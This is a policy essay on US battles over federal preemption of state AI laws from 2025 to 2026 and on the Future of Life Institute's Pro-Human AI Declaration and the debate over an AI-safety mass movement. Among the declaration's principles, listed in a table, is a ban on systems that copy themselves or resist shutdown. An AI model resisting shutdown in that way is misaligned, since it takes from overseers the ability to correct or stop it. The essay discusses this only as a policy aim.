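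Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had campaigned for years on children's safety online, and her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that any law that restrains a company burdens it, so the condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support the next evening and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to delete the ban. Early on 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

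### Who deserves the credit

The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once the compromise collapsed, senators who had been ready to accept the ban had nothing to gain by defending it. The 47 Democrats needed only four Republicans to delete the clause, and a few, such as Josh Hawley, had already objected to it. Blackburn probably mattered more than any advocacy group, because the deal with her was Cruz's last attempt to keep Republicans united.

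She is also more likely to have listened to parents' groups and Nashville musicians than to researchers from either AI community. MacKenzie had every reason to emphasise ARI's role, but the announcement lists governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups among the ban's opponents. In it, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the ban failed partly because it threatened so many laws that voters cared about.

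The ban's supporters may not have tried very hard to pass it. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* argues that the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around Trump, gave up early once the ban attracted public attention, because they avoid fights with the rest of their party.

The coalition made an obscure clause notorious within six weeks. Some House members who had voted for the bill said afterwards that they hadn't known the ban was in it, but by late June every senator knew. Safety and ethics advocates helped the opposition, though it might have won without them.

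### From the defence bill to an executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November Trump declared that the country must have a single federal standard, as the free-market legal group WLF (2026) recounts, and his allies tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress published a coalition letter against the plan, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The text of the defence bill released on 7 December did not include preemption.

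Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the privacy group EPIC contested each of the administration's moves. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order directs federal agencies, and only Congress or the courts can set a state law aside.

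The order has still had some effect. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and Colorado's legislators replaced their AI Act before any court ruled. In July 2026, months after the order's deadline, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law either. The question remains unsettled without a court ruling, and a state with a small legal budget may not want to litigate it.

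Civil-rights organisations responded to the executive order with a joint statement, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. In it, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights refused to support any ban on state and local rules without federal rules to replace them. Her wording allowed for preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, which the White House did not offer.

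### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework asking it to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* explains that courts already use a similar phrase when judging state laws that interfere with interstate commerce, but they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. The framework doesn't include the benefits, so a state law could be overridden because it slows down the use of AI, however much good it does.

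Under the framework, states could still have enforced laws of general application, such as ordinary negligence and anti-discrimination law, but Just Security gives an example of how little this exception might protect. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. These laws apply the general ban on discrimination, but because their text mentions AI, companies would argue that they are AI-specific and therefore void. The framework would also have stopped states from regulating AI development at all, or from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

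In return, the framework would have given developers some duties to protect children, but it did not address discrimination or surveillance, or require developers to test frontier models before release. Neither research community had any reason to support it. Among their allies, it might have won over only the child-safety groups, whose opposition had defeated the ban the year before.

The same thinking appeared in the Senate that June. AESOP Academy (2026), citing Axios and The Hill, describes talks led by Senator Marsha Blackburn about trading preemption for the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which protects performers from AI imitations.

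Businesses argued for preemption on other grounds. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) had asked for temporary preemption because differing state rules harm national security and the economy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. The worry about differing state laws is reasonable in principle, but so far states have closely copied each other's laws on frontier AI, as New York did with California's.

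### What the House bills would override

Each major proposal since the 2025 ban would have overridden less state law or offered more in return.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, and all rules on developing it | Some child-safety duties |
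| Great American AI Act (draft), June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Published safety frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic-risk policy | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only state laws weaker than the federal one | Full text not yet released |

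The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model in April.

The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks much like those California requires. They would also have to hire licensed auditors for twice-yearly checks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The federal testing centre would get $100 million a year and a basis in law, but its authority would end after three years.

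In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for those three years, but they could still regulate how AI is used. Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that this would override a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, as well as part of another California law on watermarking. Watermarking and training data disclosure had been two of the least controversial ideas in the 2023 dispute over the pause letter.

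The main legal dispute was over which state laws count as regulating development. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because, in practice, the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government may do. Similarly, if companies can comply with a state law on deploying chatbots to children only by retraining the model, a court may decide that the law regulates development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, but he is less sure about state laws on children's chatbots.

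The same point was central to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of 18 June with more than 130 signatories. They argued that a company must change how it trains a model to stop it from explaining how to build a bioweapon, producing child sexual abuse material or denying loans because of race. Members of either research community could endorse that argument because it applies to both sets of harms. The signatories also expected companies to exhaust state attorneys general with lawsuits, even ones the companies were likely to lose.

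AI Now, Data & Society and Access Now signed the June 2026 letter with the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union, musicians' and writers' organisations and many parents' groups. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on risks from advanced systems, signed too. The signatories therefore meet the definition of a cross-community coalition, though very few of them are safety groups.

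ARI was not on the list but campaigned in parallel. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban and released a letter from more than 200 lawmakers in 42 states. The Leadership Conference also objected to the draft because it did nothing about discrimination. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs its technology centre.

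Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Under the bill, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. They could keep laws of general application, laws on how organisations use AI, and laws protecting minors.

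The duties in the FRONTIER Act also went further than any state's. The richest developers would have to give independent verifiers access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company would get an expedited hearing.

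This change in the text, seven weeks after the draft, is probably the best evidence that the opposition influenced a federal bill. Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft to collect objections, and almost every critic had objected to the breadth of its preemption. But the objections came from unions, state legislators and the ACLU as well as from safety and ethics groups, so the result can't be credited to any one alliance. The narrowing also changed which groups stood to lose from the bill. Most state laws that ethics and consumer groups care about would survive, unless courts read "developer" very broadly. The laws at risk were now mainly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar statute in Illinois, all of which deal with AI safety.

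### The case for trading away state laws

Discussion of a different kind of bargain had begun soon after the 2025 vote. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed permanent federal transparency rules for frontier models and a three-year preemption of state AI laws. General laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would still apply to AI.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht urged safety advocates to negotiate. He argued that voters were increasingly worried about AI's effects on jobs and children, not about frontier models. As these worries grew, unions and child-safety groups would dominate the coalition that had beaten the ban, and they would have little reason to use their influence on catastrophic risk. If safety advocates had only a clause in someone else's bill, the sponsor would cut it first when the bill needed another vote.

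Political spending would make this worse. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had started with $100 million. Leicht doubted that it could defeat a popular child-safety bill but thought it could easily get a clause on frontier AI removed from one. Other campaigners might then decide that safety groups attract trouble and stop inviting them to meetings. He concluded that the safety community should trade away its opposition to preemption while it still had bargaining power.

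He wanted more than Ball had offered, at least light testing of models before release or basic rules for the companies that build them. But he wanted the preemption to cover more subjects than the federal law, and he advised safety advocates not to add provisions on present harms, which would put off the other side. The safety community would therefore get federal frontier rules partly by trading away other groups' state laws.

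Leicht recommends that talks begin in private, and that organisations with commitments to a coalition express "mild alibi reservations" in public while quietly telling congressional offices that they won't fight the deal. He thinks this might avoid "visibly throwing established allies under the bus". An ethics organisation that read Leicht's essay would have good reason to ask its safety partners what they were saying in private.

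States can't do some of this work well, as Bullock points out, and that is a better argument for a federal law than fear of being marginalised. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors under a vague statutory standard, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements and remove the lax ones. California can't make xAI say anything useful in its safety framework, because a brief, general description meets SB 53's requirements. Without a federal statute, officials improvise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

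Bullock nevertheless judged the June draft harmful overall because of its preemption. He would accept a one-to-one exchange, in which federal rules on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports replace state rules on the same subjects. Broader preemption would block laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when more capable models may make today's rules inadequate. It would also turn child-safety groups and other powerful groups against the bill by overriding their laws without offering them anything in return.

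Others questioned whether the two subjects belong in the same bill. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that Congress should judge a federal framework on whether it improves oversight, and not expect it to settle every question about state authority. The signatories of the June letter likewise wanted Congress to pass the useful parts of the draft without the rest. That would be the best outcome for both communities, but it doesn't account for why Obernolte was negotiating. An earlier Lawfare article (2025), replying to Ball and two other writers, treated the preference for uniform national rules as a rule of thumb, worth following only while it produces better law.

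Leicht was right that Congress would be slow, since it still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. His other predictions look weaker. He doubted that "warning shots", frightening incidents short of a catastrophe, would help safety advocates much. But Trahan joined the negotiations because of Mythos, and by July a bipartisan bill offered considerably more than Leicht had asked for while overriding much less state law. Accepting his terms in 2025 would have been a bad deal for safety groups.

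Safety groups may have had reasons other than loyalty for refusing. Bullock thinks an overwhelming majority of the safety community would have supported the June draft, or at least stayed neutral, if it had clearly preempted only frontier laws. If that is right, safety groups defended their allies' laws partly because they expected to need new state laws too.

### The September letter

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about what a federal law should contain. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), refers to a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents and to several whistleblowers. The signatories asked for binding safety standards written by the government instead of companies, and for mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models. They also wanted the federal law to set a floor, so that states could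 still add stronger rules.

The letter is a useful test of Leicht's prediction because it concerns passing a law rather than stopping one. It can also be compared directly with the letter Demand Progress organised three months earlier.

| | June 2026 letter | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reject the Great American AI Act | Set minimum terms for a frontier law |
| Safety community | Alliance for Secure AI | Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
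| Ethics community | AI Now, Data & Society | Neither |
| Unions | Teachers, service workers, communications workers and others | None |
| Consumer, child-safety and democracy groups | Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, Common Cause and many others | Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and others |
| State laws | Keep them, above a federal floor | Keep them, above a federal floor |

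Eight organisations signed both letters, and only one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, comes from the safety community. The others are Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Demand Progress Action, Design It For Us, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. These wider allies did more to connect the two campaigns than either research community did.

Some of this evidence counts against Leicht, who saw no good reason for groups concerned with other issues to endorse a policy on frontier risk. Common Sense Media, the youth group Design It For Us and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed a letter that calls AI a plausible threat to human existence, and child-safety groups had not pushed out safety advocates. But the unions fit his prediction closely. Many signed on to block a bill, and none signed on to propose one.

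It is unclear why the ethics groups AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR and the Leadership Conference did not sign. They may have declined, or nobody may have asked them. The text gave them few reasons to sign. It did not mention discrimination or surveillance, even in a closing sentence that named whistleblower protection and chatbots for children among other measures deserving Congress's attention. The nearest links to the ethics side are Public Knowledge, which had joined the 2023 appeal for Biden's AI Bill of Rights, and Consumer Reports, which had defended Colorado's law.

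The absent groups' statements elsewhere show that they agreed about state laws but wanted something different from Congress. On 16 July, the Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote to the House Democrats' commission on AI to ask for mandatory bias testing, privacy protections and help for workers whom AI displaces. It also wanted Congress to confirm liability for "disparate impact", which makes a practice unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without good reason, even when nobody intended to discriminate. It asked the commission to exclude any preemption language, a firmer position than Wiley's in December. In August, its technology centre called a Senate committee's session on several technology bills a missed opportunity (The Leadership Conference, *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, 2026).

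The AI Now Institute signed the June letter and also made preemption part of its advice to local campaigners against data centres, in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. DAIR signed neither letter, but that is not enough to tell what its researchers think.

Both sides wanted companies to test their systems, but each wanted tests for the harms it was concerned about. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would assess only catastrophic risk. Anyone who supports independent audits in general could support the bill, but it would give a civil-rights group no new protection. The safety groups had obtained the part of a joint audit that they wanted, and in September they asked for that part to be strengthened but did not ask for the audits to cover other harms.

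But they did not abandon their allies' state laws. The September signatories, including seven safety organisations, said a federal floor was part of the minimum they would expect from any frontier law. This came close to publicly rejecting the trade Leicht had proposed.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Cantwell proposed her own framework for frontier AI. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in response, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules with a single one.

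Trahan, by contrast, published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November that changes its clause on state laws to "floor preemption". The act would override weaker state laws on the subjects it covers but leave more protective ones in place. Both letters had asked for this, but the timing suggests another reason. Democrats had won the midterm elections about two weeks earlier and will hold both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so Trahan no longer needed to concede as much to Republicans to get a bill through the House.

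A federal floor would remove most of the strain between the allies, because nobody would have to give up a stronger state law to get a federal one. But courts would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Under the July summary of the FRONTIER Act, penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The answer for New York depends on whether a judge compares the two laws as a whole or clause by clause. Trahan has not yet released the bill's text, which might settle the question.

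A bigger difficulty is that a floor gives the technology industry very little, because companies would have to obey a federal law and still follow whatever stricter rules California or New York adopts. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if Democrats control both chambers, they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. They will also need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to eliminate the state laws that a floor would protect.

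## Broad public declarations and the argument over a mass movement

A federal law on frontier AI will need votes from both Republicans and Democrats, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been trying to build public pressure on both parties since October 2025. Its broadest attempt is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, endorsed by union leaders, evangelical pastors, progressive Democrats and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. People in AI safety disagree about whether such alliances help them. Some want a mass movement, while others expect that they would lose control of it and lose the influence they already have.

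### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026 to ratify a text written over several workshops. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Those who agreed to be interviewed said Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, had invited them. One had also attended a trial meeting in Manhattan.

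FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, told Nguyen that she had seen corporate views dominate other events because of the companies' size and money. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed those principles, and all three now run companies that compete to build the most capable models. Principles evidently don't restrain the people who sign them unless somebody can enforce them.

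Every principle won approval from at least 94% of the guests at the New Orleans event. FLI had chosen the guests and left out the people most likely to object, which makes this agreement less surprising. But the guests did have different politics. Those profiled on the event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as well as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Common Cause and PauseAI US.

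The two research communities were also both represented there, though safety organisations sent the larger contingent, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). On the ethics side, the page lists the ACLU's head of analytics, whose team does the organisation's technical work on algorithmic justice, and the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics. It also lists the heads of TechEquity and the Tech Justice Law Project, which work on technology's effects on workers, tenants and consumers.

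### Who signed and who did not

By December 2026 the declaration had roughly 900 individual and 300 organisational endorsers, some of them listed twice. Anyone could sign, and the endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, a bus driver and a seventh-grader. About twenty were staff or co-founders of FLI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself, the main federation of American unions, did not. FLI at first gave reporters the federation's name as a signatory, and Nguyen's article carries a correction.

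Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation, is the best-known endorser from the ethics community. Other endorsers close to that community include Marc Rotenberg and his Center for AI and Digital Policy, TechEquity, Tech Justice Law, and the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who signed as an individual. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson are not on the list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the privacy group EPIC, the Leadership Conference and the four research institutes are also absent. The ACLU and the Heritage Foundation sent people to New Orleans, but neither organisation signed.

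None of the missing ethics groups seems to have explained its absence in public. A general dislike of coalitions can't be the reason, because the AI Now Institute lists DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, CDT and EPIC as members of the coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan of July 2025. About ten other members of that coalition, including the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project, later endorsed the declaration. The ethics institutes joined only the Action Plan, which an ethics institute had helped to organise.

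The other signatories may have put some of them off. A civil-rights group that represents immigrants would have to explain to its members why its name appears with Bannon's. But the declaration also omits the subject that brought the ethics community together, which is a simpler explanation.

### Thirty-three principles

Hardin groups the principles under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, protection of childhood, family and community life, individual freedom, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. Each theme spans several communities. The main principles are sorted below, roughly by who had campaigned for each idea before.

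| Whose concern | Principles |
|---|---|
| Mainly the safety community | No race to superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown; no irreversible limits on humanity's future options |
| Mainly the ethics community | Rights to see, correct and delete personal data, including in training sets; no undue company influence over the rules; a way to find out why a system caused harm |
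| Both | Independent oversight and safety standards; legal liability for developers; honest claims about what systems can do; labels on AI-generated content |
| Mainly wider allies | Protection of families, faith and local communities; no exploitation of children's emotional attachment; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; no legal personhood for AI |

The third row contains much of what the two sides already agreed on when they quarreled in 2023. In its preamble, FLI attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Émile Torres make a similar complaint about transhumanism, although they count FLI's circle among those who spread it.

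But none of the 33 principles deals with discrimination. The closest is a principle on liberty, which protects free speech, religious practice and freedom of association. A system that rejects qualified Black job applicants could comply with nearly everything in the declaration. An explicit principle against discrimination might have driven away some conservatives, though it isn't known whether anyone in New Orleans proposed one. The principles also don't mention policing, welfare, immigration enforcement or pollution from data centres, all of which matter to the ethics institutes or their partners in the People's AI Action Plan.

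Some of the principles are specific enough to turn into law. Endorsers want criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children. They want deadlines for filing lawsuits to allow for harms that take years to appear. They also want an AI system that does the work of a lawyer or therapist to be held to the same duties as the human professional, including disclosing conflicts of interest.

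Others settle very little. Endorsers want to avoid "AI monopolies", but there is no test for one, and they want the benefits of AI "shared broadly" without choosing between taxes, wages and public ownership. Independent overseers would review highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", but the declaration doesn't specify who would appoint them or who would decide what is obvious. It also contains no position on whether Congress should override state laws, the biggest question in American AI policy when the declaration appeared.

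Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* didn't have to accept every principle. According to its PDF, they agree with "the spirit" of the list, and only FLI signed the preamble. The Project Liberty Institute noted in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas warned against this kind of agreement when they called shared but vague principles the worst of both worlds. Parts of the declaration are concrete, which makes it better than that, but a legislator could vote either way on most bills and still claim to respect its spirit.

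### One demand instead of thirty-three

FLI's previous public statement, in October 2025, was much narrower. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The declaration's third principle repeats that demand almost word for word.

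Many of the prominent signatories are also the same. A summary of FLI's press release lists Bengio, Bannon, Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Richard Branson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the first to sign the 2025 statement, and all six endorsed the later declaration. Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry signed the 2025 statement but do not appear on the later list.

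The 2025 statement is the purer example of an incompletely theorized agreement. An evangelical who thinks people shouldn't make a rival to humanity and a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control one could both sign it, because neither had to accept the other's reason. The declaration is more like California's SB 53, a package in which each partner tolerates the others' demands. Unions and parents' groups got much more of what they wanted from the declaration than from the statement.

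A single demand is also easier to check, since a government either bans superintelligence or does not. But the signatories did not specify how to measure scientific agreement or public support, or at what point a developer's next model would become illegal. No legislature has adopted the ban.

### From principles to pressure

FLI backed the declaration with advertising. Hardin describes a campaign of up to $8 million, called "Protect What's Human", in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, FLI can't support or oppose candidates, so other organisations had to do any electoral work.

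A more permanent body followed. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, with five workstreams:

- coordinating policy work across American states, Washington and other countries;
- designing technical building blocks for AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair";
- helping countries other than the US and China to cooperate;
- developing and testing campaign messages;
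- creating demand and incentives for better AI products.

FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded the coalition with Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, and three others. FLI and Project Liberty sit on the steering committee with the consultancy Ergo Impact, Omidyar Network (a large funder of technology policy work) and Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. The members include ARI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Atlantic Council and an AI governance group at Oxford. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the ACLU are not members. The coalition is therefore more a network of policy and research organisations than the popular alliance behind the declaration. Only one of its workstreams aims directly at legislation.

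Some endorsers lobbied politicians directly. Humans First, a grassroots group that had signed the declaration, pushed for a Florida bill requiring children to get a parent's permission to open accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that members led by the conservative activist Amy Kremer went to the office of the speaker of the state House to demand that the bill be passed. The state Senate had approved it, but the speaker refused to hold a vote. FLI publicised a directive that Governor Ron DeSantis gave to state agencies in the same period. This suggests that FLI had some access to him, but it is not evidence that the declaration changed his policy.

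In October, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action sent candidates a list of demands. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that the group threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who did not commit to safety regulations. On the same day, a political committee called Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against candidates backed by the AI industry. It targeted candidates from both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. The names and timing suggest that the two efforts are connected.

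Democrats then won both chambers, but that doesn't show that the threat worked, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Crediting either group would require evidence that a candidate changed position after receiving the letter, or that concern about AI swayed enough votes to decide a close race.

In November, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over systems that the plaintiffs say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The first three had endorsed the declaration. The plaintiffs therefore include a safety organisation and wider allies, but no group from the ethics community.

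A broad principle is hard to pursue through a lawsuit. Judges will want to know which legal duty each company broke and how that harmed the plaintiffs, and they may be reluctant to halt an industry's research over harm that has mostly not happened yet. In early December the case was only a few weeks old, too early for a final judgment.

No law or official decision can yet be traced to the declaration, the 2025 statement, the coalition or the candidates' letter. The declaration was nine months old in December, and SB 53's sponsors needed two years and two bills to get a law passed. But those sponsors had a legislator and a draft from the start.

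### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who urged safety advocates to trade away state laws for federal rules on frontier models, also opposes building a mass movement for AI safety. He objects for the same reason, predicting that partners who care more about jobs and children would set the agenda. Safety advocates could use up their money and reputation building a movement that turned out to have little interest in frontier models.

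Research from within the movement partly supports him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, and job losses and damage to human relationships highest. Seismic endorsed the declaration.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. This is compatible with Seismic's ranking, because people can agree with a proposal and still care more about something else. Seismic's ranking is more relevant to Leicht's argument because legislators pay attention to what voters will punish them for. FLI also had an interest in showing that its principles were popular.

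A movement can also limit the concessions its leaders can make. SB 53's sponsors gave up independent audits to get Governor Newsom's signature. People who had joined a campaign because human control is "non-negotiable", the declaration's term, might have called that a betrayal. Leicht sees safety advocates' room to bargain as one of their main assets, and angry members would reduce it.

### What the slogan covers

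Another worry is that "pro-human" means different things to different endorsers. A religious conservative may want to protect the family from machines that imitate friendship, and a union may want employers to keep paying people. Many safety researchers would welcome very advanced AI if they were confident people could control it. All of them can oppose a "race to replace" humans, but they would want different laws.

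Humans First shows how quickly the differences can emerge. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes the group's March 2026 meeting in a New York church hall, where people from left and right gathered to oppose the technology companies. Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, represented Trump's supporters. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump, and endorsed the declaration as a member of the Center for AI Safety. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" committed to an "America First AI policy", with Kremer as its leader.

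Humans First may still be useful to its former partners after the change. A conservative group may get a hearing from Republican legislators that a mixed one would not, and Humans First is still listed as an endorser. But the cross-party experiment lasted about a month, and people who had joined it from the left were now associated with a group that campaigned for politics they didn't share.

Endorsers of the declaration could cite it to support or oppose the Florida bill, because the bill sets their goal of protecting children from manipulative chatbots against their support for privacy and free speech. A company can hardly require parental permission without finding out who is a child, so the bill's opponents included people who object to age-verification software and digital identity documents.

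### Does a second cause cost credibility?

Safety researchers also have a professional reason to be careful. Officials consult them because they can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and officials trust that advice more if they think the adviser has no other agenda. They may see an expert who also campaigns against AI companions or for unions as another activist.

The best evidence for this worry in the American cases is that Ted Cruz used Kamala Harris's broad definition of AI safety to attack model testing. But Cruz opposed the rules on companies anyway, so the second cause may only have given him an argument to use against them.

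The Washington Examiner's headline calls the origins of Humans First "odd" because it traces a conservative campaign back to effective altruists. This coverage points to a different danger, since a reader could easily conclude that wealthy safety donors had manufactured a popular revolt. That also damages credibility, but a group can address it by being open about who funds and organises it, without giving up its allies.

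### Replies from people who want a wider base

The most practical reply comes from Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who told Nguyen that her union on its own could press for child safety but could worry legislators only so much. If it acted with other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party, legislators would have reason to be nervous. She called the declaration a first step, in which people agree on principles before they force the government to act.

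Her argument assumes that legislators respond to broad coalitions. Its supporters would probably cite the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws, though that vote is better evidence that such coalitions can block legislation than that they can pass it.

Critics of a mass movement prefer to advise government directly, but that approach has had failures too. People close to the safety community helped shape the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order without any popular campaign, and hardly any voters knew the duty existed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Expert advice may be enough to get a friendly administration to adopt a rule, but it leaves nobody outside government to defend the rule when that administration loses power.

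The publication Transformer has likewise argued that the safety movement needs "normies", meaning people outside the field's small social world. Ben Cumming of FLI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue has Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fighting for the same thing. In New Orleans, Javorsky repeatedly heard people say that they wouldn't have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right first. Someone who believes that has little reason to stay out of a coalition over taxes or abortion. The argument would not persuade an ethics researcher who thinks loss of control is a fantasy.

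Allen partly concedes the critics' point about control. By his account to Nguyen, he told the New Orleans meeting that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one. Supporters can argue that this is a reason for safety researchers to take part. People are angry about jobs, children and data centres whether or not the researchers join in, and if the researchers stay out, nobody in the movement will have much reason to ask for tests of frontier models.

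### Which of these claims can be tested

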